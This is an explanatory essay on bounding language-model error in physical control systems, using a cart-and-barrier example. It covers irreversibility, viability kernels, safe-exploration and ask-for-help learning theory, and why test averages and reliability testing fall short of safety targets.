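# Bounding language-model error in physical systems where mistakes cannot be undone

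## What does it mean for a language model to drive a physical controller?

Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, hold that when a large language model helps control physical equipment, bounding its error matters more than improving its average performance, because physical harm can be irreversible. They assert this in one sentence of a long survey, without a proof or an experiment. A large language model is a program trained on enormous amounts of text to produce more text, which can include a temperature setting, a route or control code. Engineers have begun to connect such models to robots, cars, buildings and laboratory instruments. Developers usually compare models by their average performance over many trials, such as a success rate or a mean error, so if the claim is right, it changes what they should measure before connecting a model to a machine.

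A cyber-physical system consists of computers, networks and physical equipment that act on one another, as in a robot or a power grid. Control engineers call the physical thing under control the plant, whether it is a chemical works, a drone or the air in a room. A controller is a fast program that reads sensors and commands the actuators, which are the motors, valves and switches that move the plant. Controllers are decades older than language models, and engineers can often prove how they will behave. The language model adds a semantic proposal, which is a goal, setting, constraint, plan or piece of code that a controller may carry out.

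The running example is a cart on a straight track. The cart is the plant, a motor is its actuator, and a solid barrier stands 10 m from the start of the track. Every 2 seconds a language model reads an instruction and a camera image and returns a new target position. The correct target is 8 m. The controller drives the cart towards the latest target, adjusting the motor many times a second. The cart's safe set, meaning all the states that satisfy its physical limits, contains every position short of 10 m. A constraint violation occurs when the plant leaves the safe set, here by hitting the barrier, or when a command exceeds a permitted limit, such as a motor current above the rated maximum. A target of 11 m is a bad proposal, but it causes a collision only if the controller acts on it for long enough.

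### Four ways into the loop

Du and Chan sort language models in control systems by how closely they connect to the fast control loop. They argue that a closer connection weakens the guarantees an engineer can give. *From Detection to Action* (2026) describes a similar range in building automation, robotics and manufacturing, from models that choose actions directly to models that only plan or supervise.

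The model is farthest from the actuators when it works as an interpreter, turning untidy context such as logs, images or a spoken goal into an estimate or a goal that the controller can use. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes something close to this in the company's driverless cars, which use a vision-language model, a language model that also takes images, trained using Google's Gemini. If a vehicle is on fire on the road ahead, the lanes may still be physically clear, but the vision-language model can contribute a signal that prompts the car to turn around or take a different route. The fit with the survey's category is loose, because the signal goes into a larger neural network that generates trajectories, which a separate onboard layer then checks. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*,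 this larger network now controls the vehicles in Waymo's commercial fleet.

A supervisor sets a controller's targets, limits, or gains (how strongly the controller reacts to a deviation). Sawada, Mizuno and colleagues (2025), in *Office-in-the-Loop*, tried this with a language model in a 322-square-metre office in Yokohama with seven air-conditioning units. They gave the model sensor readings, a heat map of the room and the workers' own reports of comfort, and it returned temperature settings. Electricity use fell by up to 47.92% against the baseline, and comfort rose by up to 26.36%. The system sent its settings to the occupants, who could apply them at the thermostat, so the model did not control the units directly.

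Field trials like that one are rare. Neubauer, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*, reviewed 66 studies of language models in heating, ventilation and air conditioning. Only four had reached a pilot, and none reported sustained operation. Simulations can run without occupants at the thermostat. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026), a model proposes settings for a simulated distillation column, a tower that separates liquids by their boiling points. The settings pass through a rate limiter, which restricts how fast they can change, and then to a layer of ordinary controllers, so the model never controls an actuator directly.

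The planner breaks a task into steps. On 8 and 10 December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover drove 210 m and 246 m across Mars along waypoints that Anthropic's model Claude had generated from orbital images and terrain-slope data. *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), from JPL, the laboratory that operates the rover, explains that human planners normally do this work. Before sending the commands, JPL engineers ran them through a virtual replica of the rover and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* notes that a signal takes about twenty minutes to reach the rover, so nobody on Earth could have steered it in real time. But because the plan had to be complete before the drive began, engineers could inspect it in advance.

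In the closest arrangement, the model is a direct policy that outputs the control actions itself. It is usually a vision-language-action model, which takes images and an instruction and outputs robot actions. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* presents a humanoid robot whose System 1 network reads the cameras, fingertip touch sensors and joint positions, and outputs joint-level control of the whole body, down to individual fingers. Control is direct only to a degree, since even this robot divides it into layers. eWeek's *Figure Launches Humanoid Robot Upgrade Helix 02 for Full-Body Autonomy* describes how System 2 interprets spoken requests and sequences behaviours, and System 1 turns the resulting goals into movements 200 times a second. Below System 1, a small network named System 0 sends commands to the actuators 1,000 times a second.

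### Why the model usually sits above a fast controller

Speed explains much of this layering. A language model normally generates its output one token (a short unit such as a piece of a word) at a time, and each token requires another pass through a very large network. In *Beyond LLM Serving*, Jung, Moon and colleagues (2026) timed this process on OpenVLA, an open vision-language-action model that encodes each movement of a robot arm as seven tokens. One movement took about 210 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card, and the six passes after the first token took two-thirds of that time. A robot handling objects in close contact needs a new command roughly every 33 milliseconds.

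Newer models avoid part of the problem by producing an action chunk, a short sequence of future commands, in a single inference. Jung and colleagues tested four of these models and found that each inference still took 117 to 396 milliseconds on the desktop card and 304 to 2,603 milliseconds on the kind of chip a mobile robot carries. But a chunk of sixteen commands lasts about half a second at one command per 33 milliseconds, and the model can work on the next chunk while the robot carries out the current one.

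The drawback is that the robot acts on old information. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI* that the body and its surroundings keep changing during sensing and computation, so a target can be out of date before the robot acts on it. In 43,200 simulated episodes, Jung and colleagues found that as they increased the overlap between computing and moving, the robots worked up to 3.9 times faster, but success rates fell by as much as 56 percentage points. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) also describes visible jerks at the joins when a robot simply switches to each new chunk as soon as it is ready. Waymo has dealt with the same shortage of time by training smaller models to reproduce what its largest ones do, because the largest are too big to make real-time decisions on a car.

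How quickly a controller must respond depends on the system it controls. Rooms and tanks change temperature slowly enough that a language model can replace the controller entirely. *Evaluating LLMs as Interpretable Controllers for Dynamical Systems* (2026) had five models directly control a heater and a fan, making one decision every 60 seconds for about six hours. An inference time of a few seconds hardly matters at that pace, but it would be far too slow for controlling a robot's fingers.

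Du and Chan's standard picture is therefore a slow loop around a fast one. The model issues a new setting every few seconds or minutes, and the controller holds that setting while it corrects the plant at intervals of milliseconds. Each new setting is also based on measurements that are already as old as the inference time. Even at 1 m per second, the cart covers 2 m between targets, which is the whole distance from the correct stopping point to the barrier. Du and Chan do not regard the arrangement as permanent. They keep the model out of the fast loop because engineers can currently prove things about that loop, and they acknowledge that vision-language-action models are already inside it.

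### The error, and three meanings of "bound"

To reason about a model's mistakes, Du and Chan split whatever it returns into the setting that an ideal supervisor would have chosen and an error, δ:

proposed setting = ideal setting + δ

If the model sends the cart to 8.5 m, δ is +0.5 m, and if it sends the cart to 11 m, δ is +3 m. A target of 5 m gives a δ of −3 m, but the cart only stops short, so the size of δ alone doesn't determine whether anything breaks. The survey's stability argument starts from this split between the correct target and δ, and treats δ as a disturbance to the controller, like a gust of wind.

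The error also varies under unchanged physical conditions, because the same prompt can produce different outputs. Sawada and colleagues observed this before their office trial. They described four imaginary rooms at 19, 23, 25 and 20 °C to GPT-4, set a cooling target of 22 °C, and asked how far to open each valve. One output gave a larger valve opening for the 19 °C room, which was already too cold, than for the 23 °C room. The relative sizes of the four values were consistent in only about 30% of the trials.

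The formula suits numbers better than plans. Du and Chan apply it to targets, constraints, gains and operating modes, but subtracting one operating mode from another requires first defining a distance between them. Several routes through a boulder field may also be equally good, which leaves no single correct route to measure error against. Errors in a constraint deserve separate attention. If the model places the barrier at 12 m when it is actually closer, the controller can obey that limit perfectly and still drive the cart into the barrier.

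A bound can mean several things, and the survey's claim depends on which one is meant. A worst-case bound is a limit on error that holds for every input within stated assumptions. For the cart, it might be that δ never exceeds 1.5 m in either direction, provided that the image is sharp and the instruction comes from a fixed list. The target would then never lie beyond 9.5 m. Even a million successful trials do not establish such a bound, because a single counterexample within the assumptions would refute it.

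A probabilistic bound limits how often the error exceeds a given size, under stated assumptions about the inputs. This is the form that Du and Chan adopt:

P(|δ| > ε) ≤ β(ε)

The chance of an error larger than ε is at most β(ε), where β gives a probability for each size of error. They assume such a function and do not derive one. Suppose that for the cart an error above 1.5 m has a probability of at most 1 in 1,000. A model that sends a target every 2 seconds sends 1,800 an hour, so the bound allows 1.8 such errors an hour on average. The bound also depends heavily on assumptions about the inputs. Someone who tampers with the camera image chooses the inputs on purpose, and a probability that engineers estimated from ordinary days at the track no longer applies.

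A consequence bound limits what the plant can do, whatever the model proposes. In the cart example, the bound is that the cart's position never reaches 10 m, even if the model proposes a target of 50 m. Such a bound does not restrict δ. It has to come from something other than the model, such as a safety filter that checks each command and blocks or changes the dangerous ones. It also depends on assumptions about the plant, including how well the brakes work and whether the barrier is where the map shows it. Capping the target at 9.5 m would not be enough on its own, because a fast cart can overshoot its target by more than half a metre.

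Du and Chan's sentence is about bounding the model's error, which literally means a worst-case or probabilistic bound on δ. Yet the safeguards they recommend next include filters that screen every command before it reaches an actuator, which don't reduce δ. On the literal reading, a team that wants to run the cart has to wait until somebody can bound the model's error. If a consequence bound also counts, the team can start with a model whose errors nobody has bounded, provided the team has the brakes and the barrier's position right.

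## How does irreversibility change what counts as safe?

The case for bounding a model's error first rests on the word "irreversible", which Du and Chan apply to cyber-physical systems as a whole. Their examples include both greenhouses and robot arms. Overheating a greenhouse for ten minutes and closing a robot's gripper on someone's fingers are both errors, but only the greenhouse goes back to normal. An outcome is irreversible if no available action can restore what was lost within the time and cost that matter. By this definition, irreversibility comes in degrees, because it depends on how long people can wait, what they can pay and what they can do.

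Suppose a language model sets an office to 26 °C when the occupants wanted 22 °C. Somebody corrects the setting and the room cools over the next hour, with only some discomfort and wasted electricity. If the model overheats a chemical reactor, the batch is ruined, but the company can replace it for the price of the ingredients and a day's production. If a press crushes a worker's hand, no payment can restore it. How far an error can be undone also depends on where it happens. An extra four degrees is trivial in an office but may ruin the stock in a vaccine store.

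Designers of industrial machinery already grade injuries by whether they are reversible. According to Pilz's *EN ISO 13849-1*, the machine-safety standard of that name separates slight, "normally reversible" injury from serious injury, which is normally irreversible or fatal. Designers combine that grade with how often people face the hazard and whether they could avoid it to determine how reliable the machine's safety functions must be.

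Whether a mistake can be undone depends partly on who is there to undo it. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that a robot helicopter cannot recover from a crash on its own. A technician with spare parts might repair it, at a cost to the owner. A tow truck can free a car stuck in sand, but nobody is on Mars to free the Perseverance rover. Recovery also depends on what the system knows. In one of Moldovan and Abbeel's examples, a robot has two equally likely maps, and each shows a way home by a different turn. The robot can be certain that a return route exists and still not know which turn to take.

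### The point of no return

A system can become unsafe well before anything breaks. Take the cart again, with its barrier 10 m from the start, and suppose that full braking slows it by 2 m/s every second. From a speed of v metres per second it then needs this many metres to stop:

stopping distance = v² / (2 × 2)

A cart that can brake at no more than 2 m/s² needs 4 m to stop from 4 m/s. If it is heading for a barrier at the 10 m mark, it must start braking by the 6 m mark. At the 7 m mark, still moving at 4 m/s, it has broken no limit and is still in its safe set, but even with full braking it will hit the barrier 1 second later at 2 m/s. It has passed the point of no return, the moment after which no available control action can prevent a violation, even if none has yet occurred.

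Roboticists call the states beyond that point inevitable collision states. *Inevitable collision states* defines one as a state from which a collision eventually occurs whatever trajectory the robot follows, and says a robot should never enter one. In *The region of inevitable collision*, LaValle gives the example of a vehicle doing 100 km/h two metres from a wall, then works through a point mass moving on a line, which is the cart's case. The region of inevitable collision grows with the square of speed because stopping distance does. The cart must start braking before the 9 m mark at 2 m/s, before the 6 m mark at 4 m/s, and before the 1 m mark at 6 m/s. For a machine that stops the moment its motor does, the region is no bigger than the obstacle.

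The harm an error does therefore depends on when it arrives. Suppose the cart is rolling at a steady 2 m/s and the model sends a wrong target of 11 m. If that target arrives when the cart is at 3 m, the cart will be at 7 m when the next target arrives two seconds later. If the next target is correct, the cart brakes over 1 m and stops at 8 m, where it should. If the wrong target arrives when the cart is at 7 m, the cart passes the point of no return one second later and hits the barrier half a second after that, before the model sends another target.

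A controller that only checks whether the cart is short of 10 m would approve of the cart at 7 m doing 4 m/s. Safety has to mean staying where recovery is still possible, and viability theory, a branch of mathematics, makes this precise. Heim, von Rohr and colleagues (2019), in *A Learnable Safety Measure*, define the viability kernel as the largest set of states from each of which some action keeps the system inside the set. For the cart moving forwards, it contains every state in which

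position + v² / 4 < 10

with position in metres. Any state outside the kernel leads to failure in finite time, as *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) notes. The system may get back inside afterwards, but possibly only by way of the failure, as when somebody winches the damaged cart away from the barrier.

Heim and colleagues illustrate the kernel with a toy spaceship that hovers above the ground and has five possible states. State 5 is a crash. In state 4 the ship has not crashed, but gravity is too strong for its thrusters. In state 3 it can stay up forever, but it can never climb back to states 1 and 2. The ship is therefore safe in state 3 even though its descent there was irreversible, so irreversibility is not the same as danger. However, only one action in state 3 keeps the ship from crashing. Heim and colleagues propose to measure safety by how many such actions remain. This measure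 is useful for a language model, whose output can vary under an unchanged prompt, because a state with a single acceptable action requires more consistency than the model may have.

Finding the kernel is harder for most machines than for the cart. Reachability analysis instead starts with the failure states and works backwards to every state that cannot avoid them. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) warns that existing methods for computing viability kernels typically divide the states into a finite grid, and may therefore classify unsafe states as safe. Its own method overestimates the dangerous region at any grid resolution, so it errs on the side of caution. LaValle saw no practical way to determine accurately whether a state lies in the region of inevitable collision once robots can swerve and there are more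 obstacles. One of his examples is a small plane that has flown into a cave. If the plane cannot turn round, the whole cave belongs to the region, even where the plane has not yet hit anything, and so does any approach from which it can no longer avoid entering.

Every such calculation also depends on its physical assumptions. If water on the track halved the cart's braking to 1 m/s², the cart would need 8 m to stop from 4 m/s. Its point of no return would move back from 6 m to 2 m, and a speed limit based on dry-track braking would no longer protect it.

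### Why good decisions cannot repay a fatal one

The cart's model takes its chances 1,800 times an hour. Suppose that each decision carries a 0.1% chance of disaster, given that no disaster has happened yet. The chance of surviving N decisions is then a product:

survival after N decisions = 0.999 × 0.999 × … = 0.999^N

It is about 37% after 1,000 decisions, or a little over half an hour, and about 17% after an hour. Good decisions cannot raise it again, because no factor in the product can exceed 1. In a sum, by contrast, a large later gain can make up for an early loss.

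*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot that earns 100 points for each delivery and loses a point for every time step on the way. The direct route takes 10 steps but runs through a crowd, where on each trip there is a 1% chance that someone destroys the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points a trip and the safe route 80, so a designer who compares averages per trip will choose the direct route, even though a robot that keeps taking it will almost certainly be destroyed.

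Over many trips, however, somebody will almost surely destroy a robot that always goes through the crowd, and it will earn nothing after that. On these numbers, its expected lifetime earnings are 8,910 points. A robot on the safe route passes that total on its 112th trip. Expected running totals, which are also averages, favor the safe route from the 23rd trip. The average per trip is misleading because it leaves out the chance that the robot will not survive to make the next trip.

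Baumann and colleagues call a reward process ergodic if the average over one very long run equals the average over very many parallel runs. A state that a robot can never leave, such as being broken beyond repair, can make the two averages differ. Moldovan and Abbeel informally describe an environment as ergodic if "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". They add that most physical systems are not ergodic, since they would break before a learning program had explored them properly.

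### Exploring without getting stuck

This assumption has done the most damage in reinforcement learning, where a program, called the agent, learns by trying actions and collecting numerical rewards. Many reinforcement learning algorithms come with a proof that they will eventually perform well. These proofs usually assume ergodicity, because an agent that can recover from any action can try them all.

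Moldovan and Abbeel replaced the assumption with a requirement. Their agent may explore only in ways that would let it return to its starting state whenever it is recalled, with a probability the user chooses. Deciding whether any such way of exploring exists is NP-hard, which means roughly that no known method is fast in every case. They therefore enforced a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly but that also rules out some safe exploration. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) starts the agent with a small set of states and actions known to be safe. The method assumes that safety changes smoothly from one state to the next, so a rover on an unknown map could extend the set step by step while avoiding places where it might get stuck.

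Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied agents without such restrictions that are guaranteed to approach optimal behaviour in any environment a computer could simulate. The guarantee requires an agent to keep trying everything. The paper proves that, unless the environment offers near-perfect rewards forever, the agent will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1. An incapacitated agent is one that can no longer do anything that would lead to its destruction, which for a capable machine in the real world implies a large loss of other abilities.

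An agent that has fallen into a trap still meets the definition of optimality, because even the best possible behaviour from inside the trap would earn no more than the agent does.

### Asking for help

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, put survival itself into the objective. At each step their agent receives an input and either picks an action or queries a mentor, a supervisor who shows what they would do. The payoff of a step, μ, is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened so far. The chance of getting through all T steps is then

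μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

which holds even if the risks at different steps are related. The agent never observes these payoffs, because in reality people see whether a catastrophe happened and not how likely it was.

An agent's regret is how far it falls short of a reference, here the mentor's chance of survival minus the agent's own. Plaut and colleagues require the total regret to approach zero as T grows. Ordinary online learning, in which a program learns while in use, adds up the payoffs and requires only that the average regret per step approach zero. That permits any number of disasters as long as their frequency approaches zero. An agent that made 100 fatal errors in its first 10,000 steps and 1,000 in its first million would have cut its average from 1% to 0.1%, and it would meet the ordinary standard if that trend continued.

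The first main result concerns an agent that aims to become self-sufficient, so that the share of steps on which it queries the mentor approaches zero. In the worst case, its regret approaches 1, which means that the mentor would have survived and the agent almost certainly does not. The proof divides the possible inputs into many sections so that a query in one reveals nothing about the right action in another. The agent has too few queries to cover every section, so it has to guess in the rest.

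Many wrong guesses can make survival unlikely even when each one is very unlikely to be fatal. Suppose an agent takes a million steps, divided into 10,000 equal sections, and can make 1,000 queries. At least 9,000 sections get no query, so the agent guesses on about 900,000 steps and gets about 450,000 of them wrong. If the chance that a wrong guess is fatal averages 1 in 40,000 and is never more than 1 in 20,000, the agent's chance of survival is about 1 in 77,000.

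The positive result depends on two assumptions that rule this construction out. The first is that the mentor's policy, the rule that maps inputs to actions, belongs to a class that the agent knows and that is simple enough to learn in settings where no mistake is fatal. The class must have a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension with inputs that do not cluster too tightly. Both dimensions measure how many arbitrary patterns of actions the policies in a class can reproduce. The second assumption, local generalization, is that an action the mentor showed to be right for one input is nearly as safe for a similar input. The loss in payoff is at most a constant L times the distance between the two inputs.

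Under these assumptions, Plaut and colleagues prove that a fairly simple algorithm makes both the total regret and the rate of queries approach zero. The agent keeps a weighted collection of candidate policies, occasionally queries the mentor at random, and lowers the weight of policies that disagree with the answer. It also queries when it is about to take an action that the mentor has not chosen on any earlier input close to the current one. The weighting keeps wrong actions rare, and the distance check limits the harm each one does.

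The bound on regret can shrink slowly, roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions that describe an input. With ten dimensions, halving the bound takes about two million times as many steps. Regret is also measured against the mentor, so an agent that perfectly copies a reckless mentor has no regret. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid an application altogether if it has no mentor who is almost always safe.

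### Counting the future that an agent loses

Survival alone is a poor goal for a machine with work to do, because a cart can avoid hitting a barrier by never moving. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) therefore bring ordinary rewards back in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. They motivate the problem with a self-driving car, which "cannot compensate for a crash by driving superbly later", and simplify it to an example called "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two actions, one leading to high reward for ever and the other to low reward for ever, and it cannot tell in advance which is which. No algorithm can guarantee a good result here unless the agent has help or prior knowledge.

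The example shows how much depends on the method of scoring. Some earlier work compares the agent with a reference policy in the states that the agent itself reaches. An agent that has entered Hell then does as well as the reference for the rest of time, because all actions in Hell are equally bad. This is the flaw that Cohen, Catt and Hutter found in their definition of optimality. Plaut and colleagues instead start the mentor and the agent from the same state, let each go its own way, and compare what they collect:

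regret = mentor's total reward on the mentor's trajectory − agent's total reward on the agent's trajectory

If each step in Heaven gives 1 point and each step in Hell gives none, an agent that goes to Hell while the mentor goes to Heaven has a regret of T − 1, almost the largest possible.

The main theorem is that there is an algorithm whose average regret per step, on this stricter measure, and rate of queries both approach zero. It holds without resetting the agent, in environments with infinitely many states, some of them impossible to leave. The assumptions are those of the earlier paper, with local generalization now applied to where an action leads, so copying the mentor's action from a similar state must lead to similar next states. The proof splits regret into two parts, one for reaching worse states than the mentor and one for acting worse than the mentor would in the states the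 agent reaches. An algorithm that avoids catastrophe in the earlier sense keeps both small.

A criterion based on average reward can therefore account for irreversibility if it counts all the reward the agent would have received without the mistake. It still measures harm incompletely, because the size of the loss depends on when the mistake happens. Rewards in this model lie between 0 and 1 per step, so a catastrophe at the first step can reduce the total by T − 1 points, while one at the last step can reduce it by at most 1. A worker whose hand is caught in a press is hurt just as badly at the end of a shift as at the start.

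Both papers prove theorems about learning agents. They do not measure language models, so their results cannot be used to estimate how often a particular model would send the cart into the barrier. Plaut and colleagues state that their algorithm is not ready for practical use. It assumes that the agent observes the whole state, and it needs a perfect measure of how similar two situations are. Similarity is especially hard to measure for language, because two instructions that differ by one word can call for opposite actions. In ten dimensions, the bound on queries over T steps grows as T^(21/22), which is more than half a million queries for a million steps, before any constants.

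The only option the negative result leaves is to query the mentor constantly. JPL's engineers and the occupants of the Yokohama office did something close to that, and they had time to look at what the model proposed. An operator who had to approve a new target for the cart every 2 seconds would not have enough time to check each one.

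## Why can a model with a better average be the more dangerous one?

A team that cannot check each target as it arrives has to choose its model beforehand, probably by test scores. Suppose it has two candidates for the cart, whose correct target is 8 m, 2 m short of the barrier. For simplicity, assume that the controller stops the cart exactly at the target it is given, so the margin for error is the full 2 m. Model A always overshoots by 1.5 m, so it sends the cart to 9.5 m. Model B is exact in 999 decisions out of 1,000 and overshoots by 10 m in the remaining one, which puts the target at 18 m, well beyond the barrier.

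| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error | 1.5 m | 0.01 m |
| Root-mean-square error | 1.5 m | 0.32 m |
| Targets within 0.5 m of the correct one | 0% | 99.9% |
| Chance of an error larger than 2 m | 0 | 1 in 1,000 |

B has the better score in the first three rows, but only B ever hits the barrier. If the cart is waiting at 8 m, its motor can accelerate it at 2 m/s², and B sets a target of 18 m, then after 1 second the cart can no longer stop before the barrier. It hits the barrier about 0.4 seconds later, before the next target arrives. At one decision every 2 seconds, B makes its first such error after about 33 minutes on average.

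The root-mean-square error squares each error before averaging, so large errors count for more. B still scores better here, because one 10 m error in 1,000 adds only 0.1 to its mean square, while A's constant offset gives 2.25. The last row is the quantity in Du and Chan's probabilistic bound, with ε set to the cart's margin. That margin depends on the track rather than on either model, so moving the barrier to 9 m would make A hit it on the first run.

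The example combines three claims: benchmark averages do not account for how severe an error is, rare severe errors can make up most of the expected loss, and rare errors are hard to measure. They need to be considered separately because a scoring rule that accounts for severity does not make rare errors easier to find.

### Averaging the damage instead of the error

A decision theorist would object to averaging metres when damage is what matters. Expected loss is the sum of each outcome's cost multiplied by its probability. Suppose that stopping 1.5 m too far causes 1 cent of extra handling and that a collision costs $1,000. A then loses 1 cent per decision, and B loses 0.001 × $1,000, or $1. B's expected loss is a hundred times A's, and all of it comes from one decision in 1,000. Safety engineers already calculate this way. *Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) defines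 risk as an outcome's severity multiplied by its likelihood.

On this view, irreversible harm is a large cost that needs no special rule, provided that the cost includes lost future earnings, as it does in Plaut and colleagues' measure of regret. The calculation can also favour B. If the barrier is made of foam and a collision costs $5, B loses less than A, at half a cent per decision.

This reply is correct, and it narrows Du and Chan's claim. An average is a good guide if it is an average of the true losses. The remaining problem is mostly one of evidence, because the calculation requires the probability of a collision, and a test of ordinary size may reveal nothing about it. In a test of 500 decisions, B has a 61% chance of making no errors, in which case the team would estimate its expected loss at zero. If B made any errors, the estimate would be at least $2, so no result could give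 the true figure of $1.

An upper limit on the probability of a collision is useful even when the exact probability is unknown. If the team can show that the probability is at most p per decision, the expected loss cannot exceed the ordinary handling costs plus p × $1,000. The team can therefore use a bound on severe errors in the expected-loss calculation instead of having to choose between the two.

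The losses are uncertain too, because there is no agreed monetary value for a crushed hand. A total of everyone's losses also doesn't show who bears them, and the owner who saves a cent per decision may not be the person who gets hurt.

### Where strict failure targets come from

Regulators can avoid pricing each injury by setting a maximum failure rate for each grade of harm. In commercial aviation, a catastrophic failure is one that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. The rules require such failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one during the entire operational life of all aircraft of a type. Rushby shows how this becomes a number. A type with 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about 10 million flight hours. If ten subsystems each have ten potentially catastrophic failures, 100 possible failures have to share the allowance:

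1 ÷ (10,000,000 hours × 100 failures) = 10⁻⁹ per hour

The permitted rate is roughly one in a billion per flight hour for each catastrophic failure. If all 100 failures occurred at that rate, the fleet would still have one catastrophe on average during its life. The rules allow less serious failures more often, at about 10⁻⁵ per hour for "major" ones, and Rushby interpolates 10⁻⁷ for the "hazardous" grade in between.

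IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, grades safety functions by four safety integrity levels, each ten times stricter than the one below. *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* (Bishop, 2013) links level 4, the strictest, with dangerous failure rates as low as 10⁻⁹ per hour, so the corresponding figure for level 1 is 10⁻⁶. Model B makes 1.8 dangerous errors an hour, nearly two million times the level 1 figure.

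These targets start from how much harm people will accept. Nothing in the derivation ensures that anybody can check whether a system meets them.

### How much testing the cart would need

Suppose the owner wants a 99% chance that the cart will run continuously for a year without a collision. Survival is a product over all the decisions in that year, so each one needs a tiny chance of failure. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, give the conversion:

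p = −ln(1 − P) / (K × t)

Here p is the permitted chance of failure per decision, P the permitted chance of failure over the whole period, K the number of decisions per hour and t the number of hours. If P is 0.01, K is 1,800 and t is 8,760, then p is about 6.4 in 10 billion. The permitted chance of failure per hour is roughly 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, so by the standards of safety engineering the owner is asking for little more than level 1.

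A model with failure chance p gets through n independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when n × p is about 3. Therefore, after n trials with no failures, statisticians can be 95% confident that the failure chance is below 3/n, which they call the rule of three. The cart would need about 4.7 billion trials without a failure, which would take 300 years at 2 seconds per decision. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 7.4 billion trials, and testing would have to start over for a new version of the model.

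The trials also have to resemble real use. Rushby says testers must select each case with the probability it has in operation, and considers such testing feasible down to failure rates of about 10⁻⁴.

The numbers are worse for aircraft. Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a 10-hour mission. Testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for a failure, and testers running ten copies would wait 114,155 years. Fixing bugs as they appear does not help enough. In one experiment, a program's failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extrapolated that trend and found that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one alone would take 340,000 years.

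Rushby reports that experiments and theory both contradict the assumption that separate programs fail independently. If their failures were independent, three programs that each fail once in 1,000 runs would all fail together once in a billion, and combining unreliable programs would be a shortcut to a reliable system. Measuring how often they actually fail together runs into the same shortage of trials. A team that had three language models vote on the cart's target would face this problem, since glare on the camera could mislead all three.

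Systems that receive inputs less often take less time to test. Butler and Finelli's figure of 1.14 million years is for a system that receives ten inputs a second. If each test took a tenth of a second, testing would take 32 years for a system that receives one input an hour and 1.3 years for one that receives one a day. That helps with a language model that adjusts a building's temperature every hour, although each of its inferences can take longer than a tenth of a second. Tests can also run in parallel, so ten thousand simulated carts would get through 4.7 billion decisions in 11 days.

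In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini examined testing, bug-fixing trends, redundancy and good engineering practice, and concluded that even together these often fell several orders of magnitude short of what critical systems required. In a retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they stood by that conclusion but noted that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The strength of the evidence then depends on whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that marks the answers is right. If the simulated camera never fogs up, 4.7 billion trials will not reveal an error that fog causes.

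Other writers often credited the two with a fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, but they denied setting one. The limit on what anyone can show depends on the system, the evidence and the level of confidence required. If they were rewriting the paper, they would put more emphasis on that confidence, because nobody ever knows for certain that a system "fails less than once in a billion hours". The original paper left three choices where the evidence falls short: using the system with limited confidence, not using it, or openly accepting a weaker target as a political decision about risk.

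Standards prescribe how engineers must develop and check their software, with more checks where a failure would do more harm. Littlewood and Strigini found it astonishing that users of one such standard, IEC 61508, still could not agree on what following those practices proved about the finished system. The practices are harder to apply to a language model, because engineers cannot check its billions of parameters against a written specification.

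### Does software have to be this reliable?

Aircraft are far more reliable than any test could have shown in advance. Bishop calculates that the world's fleet would suffer 500,000 fatal accidents a year if each of 100 critical systems on an airliner failed catastrophically at 10⁻⁴ per hour, which is roughly the limit of practical testing. The actual number of airliner accidents was about 40, from all causes. So a lack of proof that a system is reliable is weak evidence that it is unreliable.

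Bishop argues that regulators could accept less reliable software by counting two things that a fixed failure rate leaves out. Backup systems and pilots prevent most software failures from becoming accidents, and engineers repair faults once they have caused a failure. If operators ground the fleet during each repair, the expected number of accidents over its lifetime is at most

N × p_acc / p_fix

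where N is the number of dangerous faults, p_acc the chance that a failure leads to an accident, and p_fix the chance that engineers find and repair the fault after a failure. Bishop's example has one fault, a p_acc of 1 in 1,000 and a p_fix of 1 in 10. It gives ten failures and 0.01 accidents. The initial failure rate does not appear in the formula, so a mistake in estimating it would not invalidate the bound. If the fleet kept flying for the three months that each repair took, the bound would rise to 21 failures and 0.021 accidents. Over the 16 million hours in the example, that is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ accidents per hour, close to the aviation target. Without repairs it would be 10⁻⁷.

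Bishop acknowledges that early users could face a higher risk than later ones and that certification bodies do not accept this kind of argument. The argument also depends on most failures being harmless, since people can learn from failures this way only if they usually survive them. Nothing stops the cart from hitting the barrier once it has a bad target, so its p_acc is 1, and the same formula then allows ten collisions instead of 0.01.

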